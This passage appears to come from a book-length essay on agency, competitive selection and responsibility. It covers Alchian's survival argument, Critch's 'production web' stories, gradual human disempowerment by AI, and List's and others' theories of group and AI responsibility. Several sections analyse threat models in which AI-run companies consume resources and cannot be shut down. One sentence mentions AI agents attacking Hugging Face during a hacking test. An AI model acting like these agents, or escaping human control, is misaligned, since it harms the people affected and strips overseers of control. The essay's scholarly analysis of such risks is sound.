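A drawback of treating agency as a relation is that a die becomes an agent when a family rolls it to choose a restaurant. There is also no common scale for comparing setting a goal with sensing a tumour. But within one task, a hospital can measure how much a doctor adds by checking software's recommendations. It could slip 100 wrong recommendations into a training exercise and count how many she corrects. Her oversight is worth having if she catches 90, but it adds very little beyond a signature on the form if she catches 5. The rate at which she overrules the software in ordinary work would reveal less, since a low rate may only mean that the software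 is usually right.

### Ranking systems and warning of danger

Actor-network theory offers one way to compare whole systems. Latour argues that a modern nuclear plant differs in degree, not in kind, from the tools and rituals of a village in New Guinea. The plant enlists more things and more people and connects them more closely. But this ranks systems by size, which is a poor guide to danger, since a national postal service enlists far more people and objects than a canister of nerve gas.

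In *Accidental Agents*, Crowley (2022) reports a more basic objection from the geographer Andreas Malm and the anthropologist Alf Hornborg, who argue that theories of distributed agency confuse acting with merely having effects. Malm says that a meteorite makes a difference but does not act. He reserves agency for beings with minds, while Hornborg reserves it for living things. Both fear that anyone who blurs this distinction will be unable to say who is damaging the climate or who could stop it.

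Crowley replies that two of the main targets, the political theorists Jane Bennett and William Connolly, do distinguish human agency from other kinds. Connolly speaks of "micro-agents" and minimal agency in simple processes and reserves complex agency for humans. Both write to make human action wiser, and Connolly calls for general strikes across several regions. Crowley concedes that the strikers in that proposal are all human. So Connolly can roughly rank systems by complexity, but he still calls on the agents Malm and Hornborg had in mind to act.

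According to *Andrew Pickering and the mangle of practice* (Collin, 2011), Pickering wants people to respect nature's autonomy as they would an equal's in large engineering projects. Engineers who took this seriously would expect a river to respond to a dam in unplanned ways, and would build in reversible stages. This is a sensible warning, but it applies equally to every big project, so it doesn't help a planner judge which of two dams is riskier.

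Tracing a network is more useful for finding weak points inside one system. An obligatory passage point, such as the predicted times in Hillside, is a place where one failure affects the whole system. The *Palau* could cope with losing its main compass because its crew could get the same result another way. An analyst can discover both facts without deciding whether anything is an agent.

For some dangers, however, the difference between acting and having effects matters. A town can protect itself from a river by building a higher wall, because the river will not look for a way around it, but a company may respond to a new fine by moving the practice to a subsidiary. Describing the river and the company in the same terms leaves out what the town most needs to know, which is that the company may try to get around its rules.

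## Direction produced by selection and competition

An industry can move steadily towards work that a rule does not cover without anybody in it wanting that or looking for a way around the rule. Suppose small workshops are exempt from a costly safety rule. They will tend to gain business while larger ones close, and after ten years most of the industry's work may take place outside the rule, even if every owner has gone on working as before. This differs from a company moving a banned practice to a subsidiary, which somebody at the company has thought of doing.

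### Survivors that look like planners

Economists usually predict what firms will do by assuming that they maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that managers cannot use profit maximisation as a guide, because they don't know what each choice will earn. He thought economists could keep most of their predictions anyway. Firms that lose money close, whatever their managers intended, so the survivors are those that made a profit, even if only by luck. An economist who studies the surviving firms will therefore find mostly suitable methods, as if somebody had chosen those methods well.

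Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be. The travellers who are still moving were only lucky, though they look far-sighted. If the petrol is moved to another road, the traffic will shift there too, even though no traveller changes route.

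The same thing can happen with automation. Suppose many firms make identical chairs and sell them in equal numbers at the same price. A chair costs £10 to make by hand and £6 by machine. Each founder picks at random what share of the work to automate, from 0 to 100 per cent, and never changes it. Every year the less profitable half of the firms close, and the same number of new founders open firms, also picking their shares at random.

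| Year | Automation needed to survive | Average among survivors | Average after new firms open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 72.5% |

If one year's survivors occupy the top w points of the scale, the next year's occupy the top w′, where

1/w′ = 1/w + 1/100

This is because half the firms are then spread over those w points and the other half over all 100. Starting from w = 100, the level needed to survive after n years is 100 × n/(n + 1) per cent.

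No founder prefers machines, and those who start in year 9 are as likely to choose a low level of automation as those who started in year 1. Even so, someone who saw only the survivors might conclude that the industry was striving for full automation. If the government then taxes every machine-made chair £5, machines become the more expensive method. In the first year of the tax, the average level of automation among survivors falls from 95 per cent to about 50 per cent, though no firm has changed how it works.

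Interviews would not reveal what is happening in such an industry. Alchian made this point about surveys of businessmen. Even if every businessman truthfully says he doesn't adjust his workforce when wages rise, firms with fewer workers per machine will have lower costs and be more likely to survive. In the Hillside case, couriers might wait for orders in their usual places and ignore the bonus. Those who wait near Hillside would earn less, and more of them would quit. After a year, an interviewer might find that hardly any couriers work in the district, though none of those interviewed had ever avoided it.

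Alchian believed that real managers copy successful firms rather than act at random, and that they sometimes improve on those firms by copying them imperfectly. Imitation makes the change faster. If each new chair-maker copied a survivor, a firm in year 9 would need to automate 99.8 per cent of its work to survive, instead of 90 per cent.

Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, notes that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation claim Alchian's paper as support. The defenders have to be careful, because a firm can survive just by doing better than its actual rivals. If those rivals were all badly run, the survivor may be too.

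Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck. To find out, one would need to know how many similar companies started and what risks they took.

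### Replacing the participants

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this idea testable. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. If the people at the front change places with those at the back, the group still arrives.

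His main example is a set of stories about a "production web" of automated companies. In the first, software replaces managers and later engineers, and the companies stop using banks, which have fallen behind. In the second, software replaces the engineers first. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies. In all three, the companies end up trading among themselves and using up resources people need to live, and nobody can shut them down. The stories illustrate how an outcome can depend much more on competitive pressure than on who gives way to it first, but they are not evidence that this outcome will happen.

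Critch's idea suggests a test in three steps:

1. Choose a direction that one can measure, such as the automated share of an industry's work.
2. Replace some participants, or let different ones take the lead, and see whether the direction persists.
3. Leave the participants alone, change the pressure on them, and look again.

In step 2, a founder who refuses on principle to use machines closes in the first year and the others carry on, so the chair industry keeps its direction. In step 3, the tax reverses that direction without replacing anyone. Critch points out that it can be easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay away. Similarly, a single chair-maker who stops at 50 per cent automation will soon go out of business, but if a law holds every firm to 50 per cent, none of them loses its place in the market.

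Passing this test is not a sign of agency. A traffic jam passes it, since the jam persists while cars leave at the front and join at the back. Critch declines to call these processes agents because he thinks the label would cause more confusion than it is worth. But group agents, such as a council that keeps its policy when its officers change, can also pass the test, so an investigator needs another way to distinguish them from processes driven only by competition.

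One way to distinguish planning from selection is to announce a change in advance. Suppose the government says in year 8 that a tax on machine-made chairs will begin in year 10. An organisation that plans ahead would start hiring carpenters in year 9. An industry of firms that never change would keep automating through year 9 and change direction only once the tax made the automated firms unprofitable. If an industry prepares for the tax, somebody is looking ahead, but it may be each manager separately rather than the industry as a whole.

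The two descriptions of the process also suggest different remedies, which are to make each company and AI system care about human survival or to reduce the competitive pressure. Critch recommends both. Competition does not do all the damage in his stories, because the companies' software also has opaque objectives that nobody chose. A sceptic could reply that the pressure would be harmless if the software really served shareholders, who need air and water like everyone else and could spend their profits on protecting them. But such software would not remove the problem completely, because if a company pays to keep the air clean and its rivals do not, it bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

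### When systems stop needing people

In the chair industry, people still own the firms and buy the chairs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if competition removed people from nearly all such roles. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without people, which limits how badly people can be treated. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the importance of this dependence because we have never seen what happens without it.

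In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies have to make things that people want, and people can pay for them because companies need their work. If machines do the work, the wages stop, and most people can no longer use their spending to influence what companies make.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way, because a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This limit on harmful beliefs weakens if AI systems can produce ideas and pass them to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data for later models, and models from other companies now slip easily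 into the same manner.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police, who might refuse an order. Suppose a government raises £80 of every £100 from taxes on wages. If it lets its schools decline, it will eventually have less to spend. If the £80 comes instead from companies that run on AI, bad schools cost it very little. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which are often less answerable to their citizens.

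All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, even if every system did what its user asked and every company had a sensible reason for using it. Testing the models one by one for hidden goals would therefore not detect the problem. One part of society also cannot always correct another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people become dependent on the state at a time when it no longer needs them.

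Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Being well off now would not reliably indicate which kind is coming, because in one model they discuss, wages rise as automation advances and then collapse before automation is complete.

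The argument is persuasive about incentives but less persuasive about how much depends on them. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. Pensioners do little paid work, but in many countries they are among the voters politicians most want to please. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway's government still needed Norwegian workers and that pensioners live in states that depend on younger people. Nobody has seen a country where almost no one's work is needed, but these cases suggest that institutions can protect people for some time after the original reason for doing so has weakened.

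### Opposition and evidence

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out politics. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that strengthens the trend, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects social movements, countermovements and large differences between countries. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could also cause an upheaval before any AI was capable of it, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

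Kulveit and colleagues do discuss opposition, arguing that companies will use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, that strikes lose their force when employers have an alternative to their workers, and that AI surveillance may let states stop protests before they grow. But Jedlička is right that they describe how opposition might weaken and not how the trend might provoke more of it. The disagreement is largely about timing. Opposition is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people's cooperation, which may be before most people feel any harm.

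*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a more detailed account of how the chance could pass. Institutions that attend to whatever is most visible come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions. The paper concludes that challenging them becomes impossible, but this doesn't follow from the loss of skills. A ministry whose staff have forgotten how to draft a budget could pay to train new staff.

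*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it, and dependence on AI need not lead to either. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, has no influence over her operation, but she can make decisions again once she wakes up. An investigator should therefore estimate both how much influence people have now and how likely they are to lose it for good.

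Most of the evidence so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. Users also tended to rate conversations with such signs more highly. A company that keeps whichever version of its assistant gets the best ratings could therefore select for these effects without anyone wanting them.

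The study also suggests how effects on individuals might spread. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams win because they are quicker, and their members have stopped applying their own values to the work, more and more work will reflect values that nobody in the team holds. This is still a hypothesis, because counting troubling conversations doesn't show that these users do better in business than others.

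### The purpose of a system is what it does

In a 1979 book, the British management consultant Stafford Beer wrote that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and used the slogan for results that contradict official aims. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between garages so slowly that his car developed new faults while he waited. The company may have wanted to avoid tying up money in stock, but to Beer, as a customer, it was a system for not supplying parts. He accepted that a system's purpose comes from the observer.

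The blogger Scott Alexander attacked Beer's slogan in 2025, arguing that a cancer hospital may cure two-thirds of its patients without that being its purpose. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (Alexander, 2025), a reply to readers who had defended Beer, proposes judging a supposed purpose by the predictions it leads to. The hospital would probably accept a cheap way to cure more patients. If its cure rate were about to reach 70 per cent, it would reject a suggestion for bringing the rate back down to 66. Anyone who believes that the hospital's purpose is to cure 66 per cent would get both predictions wrong.

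Alexander also thinks the slogan encourages people to lump separate groups together. In San Francisco, some organisations build shelters for homeless people, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into shelters. Their efforts partly cancel out, and homelessness continues. Treating these groups as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness gives a poorer understanding of the situation than asking what each group is doing.

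In *Come On Scott Alexander*, Aashish Reddy replies that individuals have goals and systems have purposes. He concedes the hospital example, because cancer is hard to cure however the staff are organised. He thinks the slogan works when the result comes from the organisation's own incentives. For example, a civil service may say it wants rapid innovation but reward caution, in which case it could get a different result by changing its rules. Reddy would infer its purpose from this incentive structure, as we infer the purpose of a bird's wings without assuming that anyone designed them.

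Reddy's distinction between hard problems and bad incentives is useful, but it doesn't justify the word "purpose". Hillside lost its deliveries because of the platform's incentives, so his rule suggests that the platform's purpose is to keep couriers away. Alexander's test counts against this, because the couriers would return once the public lift had made deliveries there quick. Dan Davies, who draws on Beer in *The Unaccountability Machine*, gives a more cautious description that fits Hillside without attributing an aim to the platform. He told the New Books Network that a system has no incentives but does have "consistent patterns of response to stimuli".

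The two sides are closer than they seem. Alexander agrees that results no participant wants, such as an arms race between two countries, are useful to study, and objects mainly to calling them purposes. When a court infers a company's intention from how its system works, it can at least point to a company that adopted the system, whereas nobody adopted the arms race.

### Explaining a practice by its effects

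People who use Beer's slogan often claim that a practice exists because of what it does. In the late 1970s and 1980s, two sympathetic students of Marxism, G. A. Cohen and Jon Elster, disagreed about when this kind of claim is justified. Cohen argued that Marx's theory of history depends on such functional explanations, for example that a system of property exists because it helps production grow. Elster accepted functional explanations in biology, where a useful effect can preserve its cause through natural selection, but saw almost no place for them in social science.

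Elster wanted to know how a practice's effect keeps the practice going. Cohen answered that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them feed. Cohen thought it was enough to establish a general law that a practice appears wherever it would have the effect.

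Relying on such a pattern is risky because something else may produce it. Suppose factories with football clubs have fewer strikes. Perhaps factories have the clubs because the clubs prevent strikes. Or perhaps prosperous factories can afford both a club and good wages, and the wages prevent the strikes. To find out, one could look for cases where a club has stopped preventing strikes and see whether the owners then let it close.

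A practice can therefore legitimately be explained by its effect if it has that effect, the effect helps it survive or spread, and there is evidence of this beyond the fact that the effect suits somebody. A known mechanism is the best evidence, but Cohen was right that it isn't the only kind, since an experiment can show that a practice depends on its effect before anyone knows how. Automation in the chair industry clearly meets these conditions, because machines cut costs, firms with high costs close, and automation falls when a tax removes the saving.

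Unemployment may benefit employers by keeping wages down, but that doesn't show that unemployment exists because it benefits them. That explanation would be sound if governments that achieved full employment regularly lost investment and then office. It would also be sound if employers lobbied against job-creation programmes, but then somebody would intend the result and selection would be unnecessary.

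By the same standard, the case for gradual disempowerment is strongest for firms. Thousands of firms close every year, so competition can change an industry even if no manager changes his mind. There are only about 200 countries, and they seldom disappear, so selection affects them less. If states automate their armies and ministries, they will do so mostly because their leaders fear falling behind. Those leaders have intentions and can negotiate with one another, which the founders in the chair industry never do.

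### Who can change the direction

An investigator can look for the smallest group of people whose joint decision would alter the pressure. In Hillside, this may be the few managers who set the bonus and the routing rule. In the chair industry, it is one government, since no firm can alter the pressure. In Critch's third story, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind, so several governments would have to agree. Larger groups are generally harder to assemble, so the size of the group is a better guide to how firmly a direction is fixed than asking whether the system "wants" it.

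The investigator can also measure how far a trend has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to AI separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. These figures measure a trend's direction and speed, but not whether it is good. The competition that put carpenters out of work also made chairs cheaper, and Critch thinks that some agent-agnostic processes, such as a competitive market in services that regulate AI, could protect people.

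Investigators who treat participants as replaceable can easily overlook one who is not. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes. Competition for customers may explain why they all sold cigarettes, but people organised the influence campaign, and an investigator who looked only at market pressure would not have tried to identify them.

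## What an attribution of agency implies for responsibility and moral status

Even if a company is an agent, it takes separate arguments to show that people may hold it responsible and that they can wrong it. A rabbit looks for food and runs from foxes, so it is an agent, at least in a minimal sense. Most people think it is wrong to torture a rabbit, but nobody blames one for eating lettuces. Companies may be the opposite. People blame companies for oil spills, but when a company closes, they worry about its staff and customers, not the company itself.

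### The Herald of Free Enterprise

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost 200 people. According to List's *Group Responsibility* (2019), the official inquiry found very poor safety standards at the operator, Townsend Thoresen, but nobody bore legal responsibility to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The law required an individual culprit, but the sloppiness ran through the whole organisation. Decades later, Bant developed Systems Intentionality, a way to infer a company's state of mind from its procedures.

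List adapts a definition of a responsibility gap from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a gap when:

1. a "merely minimal agent", which can act but does not count as a bearer of responsibility, does something;
2. nobody else is fully responsible for it; and
3. a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

The ferry company's case fits the definition. The company ran its ships carelessly, the law did not hold it responsible, and its crew and managers each answered for at most part of what happened. If one man had owned and run the ship in the same way, we would have held him responsible for the deaths. The definition also covers a dog that bites a child even though its owner took every precaution, and List accepts that some gaps matter less than others.

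A responsibility gap does not prove that the company was responsible. List imagines a crowd that stampedes in a town centre because of a freak coincidence. People are hurt, but no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong, so nobody is to blame. Someone who thinks that only individuals can be responsible may likewise regard any part of the ferry disaster that cannot be blamed on individuals as bad luck. To answer this, List has to show that a company can be fit to bear responsibility, which he thinks takes more than group agency. The company must also be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and act on those judgments, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control what it does. Unlike a hurricane, a company is something outsiders can challenge with reasons, and many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments.

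A company that is careless at every level may have few of the structures that List's first condition requires. Taken strictly, the condition would excuse the worst-run companies. One reply is that a company can have a capacity and fail to use it. A careless driver could have paid attention, and a ferry company with a board could have acted on safety complaints. List also wants society to prevent the problem by letting powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to bear responsibility.

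### Licensing autonomous systems

List does not let individuals off. In his view, people are responsible for what a group agent or an AI system does to the extent that they played one of three roles:

- Enacting: a manager, official or operator knowingly and willingly carries out the act.
- Authorising: a director, owner or regulator permits it.
- Design: a founder, manufacturer or programmer shapes the organisation or the software.

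In the attack on Hugging Face, no person at OpenAI played the enacting role, since nobody had told the agents to attack. But people had authorised the hacking test, and others had trained the models and built the test environment. An investigator can ask how careful each of them was. According to List, the unpredictability of software does not automatically absolve its makers, though their shares of responsibility need not add up to what a human hacker would have borne.

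List therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is fit to bear responsibility, or if legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. Assets or insurance would back the arrangement, so that nobody could escape payment by saying that "the algorithm did it". Engineers might make a system moral by programming explicit constraints or by training it on examples of good decisions. Constraints are easier to verify but very hard to write, while training may capture human judgment better. Where neither method works, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

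Da Silva, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, thinks both halves of this proposal are mistaken. A medical system might diagnose patients better than doctors do without being able to reason morally. Regulators could test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous, so banning it for lacking moral agency would deny patients better diagnoses for little gain. Strict liability would let such a system operate, but it would hold people liable who, by assumption, are not fully responsible for the harm. He also distinguishes AI from companies. Directors control a company and agree to answer for it, whereas a programmer may lose contact with a product that keeps learning after its sale, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. He would rather compensate injured patients through a no-fault insurance scheme.

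His first objection is weaker against the whole proposal than against its first half, because List would allow the diagnostic system if somebody accepted liability. The second depends on what accepting liability means. A food company can pay for an illness it could not have prevented without admitting wrongdoing, and it can insure itself and include the premium in its prices. No-fault insurance would compensate patients equally well. But if every manufacturer paid the same premium regardless of how many patients its product harmed, the scheme would give them no financial reason to make safer products.

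### Robots with the wrong history

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that List's first option is impossible for robots, however capable they become. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that responsibility depends on how an agent came to have its values. Suppose two women have the same values and abilities, but one developed her values over a lifetime and the other was brainwashed into hers overnight. On Mele's view, the second may not be responsible for acting on them. A robot resembles the second woman because engineers gave it its values. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä extend their doubts to collectives of people and machines.

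Upbringing raises the same difficulty here as it did for Popa, so the argument needs a relevant difference between engineering and education. One possible difference is that a child gradually becomes able to examine what her parents taught her, while brainwashing bypasses that ability. But then the objection is only to engineering that bypasses it. The objection would not obviously apply to a robot that could question its values and discard some of them, or to a company whose members had rewritten the founders' charter several times.

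If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, a system can meet every condition for agency and still not be responsible for anything. Their reason differs from that of Benthall and Salge, who make responsibility depend on constitutive autonomy, that is, on how a system maintains itself now.

### Too many people to blame

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the search for a responsibility gap starts from the wrong idea of responsibility. He focuses on answerability, the duty to explain oneself to the people one has harmed. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. The driver owes it to the parents to explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it, even if they already know he drove carefully. Kiener concludes that a person is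 answerable for a harm if he caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

By this standard, many people are answerable for harm involving AI. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither decision alone would have caused the crash. But Carol and Dan both had a duty to guard against accidents, so both must answer for this one, and so must any testers, regulators and other designers whose work contributed. Kiener adds that one person's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's.

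In practice, the victims cannot question everybody, and it would be arbitrary to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that a suitable person might solve this problem by volunteering to answer.

Kiener's view is compatible with List's, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Kiener replies that a good system of answerability might leave no need for further blame unless an investigation uncovered fault. That may be true of Carol and Dan, but it seems less true of the ferry. The inquiry there did uncover fault, and relatives could have received an explanation from every employee and still reasonably wanted somebody to punish the company.

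### The accountability theorem

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, April 2026) argues mathematically for the opposite conclusion, that gaps are sometimes unavoidable. It models a group of people and AI agents as a diagram, with an arrow from one member to another wherever the first one's output influences the second. Each AI agent has two scores between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two scores.

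Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for dividing responsibility among the members:

- Attributability: only members whose actions affect an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: no member's share exceeds the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share is above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

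The theorem concerns loops that contain both people and AI agents, as when a trader reacts to a program that is reacting to her. Let n be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and a the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a mixed loop. Some outcomes depend only on the members of that smallest loop, so by the first condition only they can bear responsibility. Part of what the AI agents do is hidden from the others, and Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − a. The members can then carry at most n(1 − a) between them. This is less than the required total of 1 whenever

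a > 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. In a hypothetical trading firm with a = 0.621, the three members can together bear 3 × 0.379, or 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If a rises to 0.70, they can bear only 0.9, and no one bears the remaining tenth. If people review the AI agents' work but the agents never respond to the reviewers, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply.

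The proof has a weak step, because people can foresee a result without knowing what an AI agent will do. Suppose the trading firm loses money on half of all days. Even without any insight into the software, each member can foresee a loss with a probability of 0.5, which is above the bound of 0.3 for a = 0.70. Three members could then carry a total responsibility of 1.5. One of the formulas Tibebu and Shemtaga build on includes this background probability, but their final bound leaves it out. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption about how likely the outcome is.

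The foreseeability condition also differs from how people ordinarily judge responsibility. If a drunk driver has a one in a thousand chance of killing somebody on the way home, and does, the condition limits his share of the responsibility to a thousandth. This leaves almost all the responsibility unassigned, even though no AI is involved. Courts and most people would hold him fully responsible because he knowingly ran the risk.

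Applying the theorem to a real organisation raises another problem, because the model takes each AI agent's way of acting as fixed. In the model, an executive who bought the software or an engineer who designed it has no effect on the loop unless she is a member of it. Attributability then gives her no share of the responsibility. The model therefore leaves out List's authorising and design roles, where an investigator would usually look first.

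Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and say that this checks the model's internal consistency, not its fit to real systems. Nobody has yet measured the two kinds of autonomy in a working organisation for this purpose. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The result therefore concerns dividing responsibility among individual members, and someone who accepts List's view of companies can accept it too.

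Their advice about loops could still be useful, because a hospital may find it easier to trace a mistake if its software does not adapt to the doctors checking it while they are still deciding. But the formula also implies that longer loops are easier to govern, since each new member can carry some more of the total. That seems unlikely to hold for the victims Kiener describes, who already have too many people to question.

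### Does calling a system an agent excuse the company?

In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make the robots responsible for repairing damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers who sought this status were "merely trying to absolve themselves of responsibility". Critics of human-like language about OpenAI's agents made a similar charge in 2026.

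List answers that making a company a legal person does not excuse its directors, and that making a robot one need not excuse its manufacturer. If Kiener is right that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, blaming the robot does not reduce anyone else's blame. But a manufacturer could make each robot a separate legal person with no assets, much as shipowners place each ship in its own company, and an injured person who won her case would collect nothing. List's answer therefore depends on his requirement that robots with legal personhood have assets or insurance.

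Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, accepts that states and other formal organisations can be moral agents, but argues that present AI systems cannot, because they lack what she calls reflexive autonomy. She regards them as tools of the people and states that use them. She worries that if soldiers or governments treat a targeting system as though it could bear the duty of restraint, they may stop seeing that duty as their own. She calls this mistake "misplaced responsibility". People can make it without any change in the law, and allocating liability correctly afterwards would not solve the problem, because it lies in how they deliberate before they act.

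Denying that a system has agency can also shift blame, as when officials blamed Robodebt's false debts on administrative errors. It matters less whether an account of the harm calls the system an agent than whether it identifies who authorised the system, who designed it, what they knew, and who could have stopped it.

### Could anyone wrong a company?

Companies already have rights, such as the right to own property and to sue. List calls these rights derivative, because they exist for the sake of somebody else. A university needs to employ staff and sign contracts in order to teach, and a government that took those rights away would wrong the students and teachers. List would grant similar rights to an AI system only if this served people, or other beings that matter for their own sake.

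List thinks a thing matters for its own sake only if it is conscious or at least has the potential to be. Being conscious means that there is something it is like to be that thing, as there presumably is for a bat. He doubts that companies qualify, because neuroscientists associate consciousness with the dense, rapid feedback found in a mammal's cortex, and no company's departments exchange information in that way. He accepts that the evidence could change, and thinks AI built on brain-like hardware is more likely to be conscious than a company is.

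Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists, who think that consciousness depends entirely on how matter is organised, should be much less confident about groups. His argument runs as follows:

1. Rabbits are conscious, although they are not very clever.
2. Aliens who talked and behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked quite differently.
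3. Some of these aliens could have minds made of separate parts.
4. Less intelligent relatives of such aliens, on a level with rabbits, would also be conscious.
5. The United States has the kinds of organisation that materialists think make brains conscious, to at least the degree that a rabbit does.
6. So, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

In the third step, Schwitzgebel imagines visitors who look like woolly mammoths, enjoy Shakespeare and join our companies. Each visitor's head contains ten million tiny insects instead of neurons. No insect understands Shakespeare, but their interactions produce everything the visitor says about him. Denying that the visitors are conscious just because there are small gaps between the insects would seem to be mere prejudice.

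For the fifth step, he compares quantities of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If only one three-hundredth of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, the total is also 10¹⁴ connections. Quantity alone is not enough for consciousness, since a huge download is not conscious, but the United States also pursues goals, responds to threats, and monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau.

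One way to avoid concluding that the United States is conscious is to deny that a conscious being can have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam stipulated this for pain, and Giulio Tononi holds that consciousness exists only at the level where a system integrates the most information. Schwitzgebel finds Tononi's rule as odd as the conclusion it avoids. On his rule, one more postal ballot in a sufficiently complicated election might make every voter unconscious without changing how any of them behaved. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, tried to find a better way to exclude the United States. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replied that Kammerer's principle may not exclude real groups, makes a group's consciousness depend on odd details inside its members, and looks ad hoc.

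List's point about feedback in the cortex challenges the fifth step more directly. Andy Clark similarly suggests that consciousness needs fast, synchronised activity of the kind brains have. Schwitzgebel answers that this would exclude an intelligent, planet-sized alien merely because its thoughts took hours to cross its body. That is a fair objection to treating speed as necessary for every possible mind, but it is weaker against List, who relies on the best available evidence about which things are conscious, and that evidence comes from animals.

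Another possibility, which David Chalmers raised without endorsing, is that the United States does clever things mainly because its citizens are clever, and only to a small extent because of how they are connected. The alien's insects are individually stupid, so its intelligence has to come from their organisation. Chalmers's suggestion fits many companies that might interest an investigator, where a few able people do most of the thinking.

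Even if Schwitzgebel is right, little follows about how to treat a country or a firm. He does not claim to know what it feels like, if anything, for the United States to enforce an embargo. We cannot tell whether dividing the country in two would harm it without knowing whether it can suffer, and from what. List treats consciousness as necessary but perhaps not sufficient for moral status.

### What people say about a corporation's feelings

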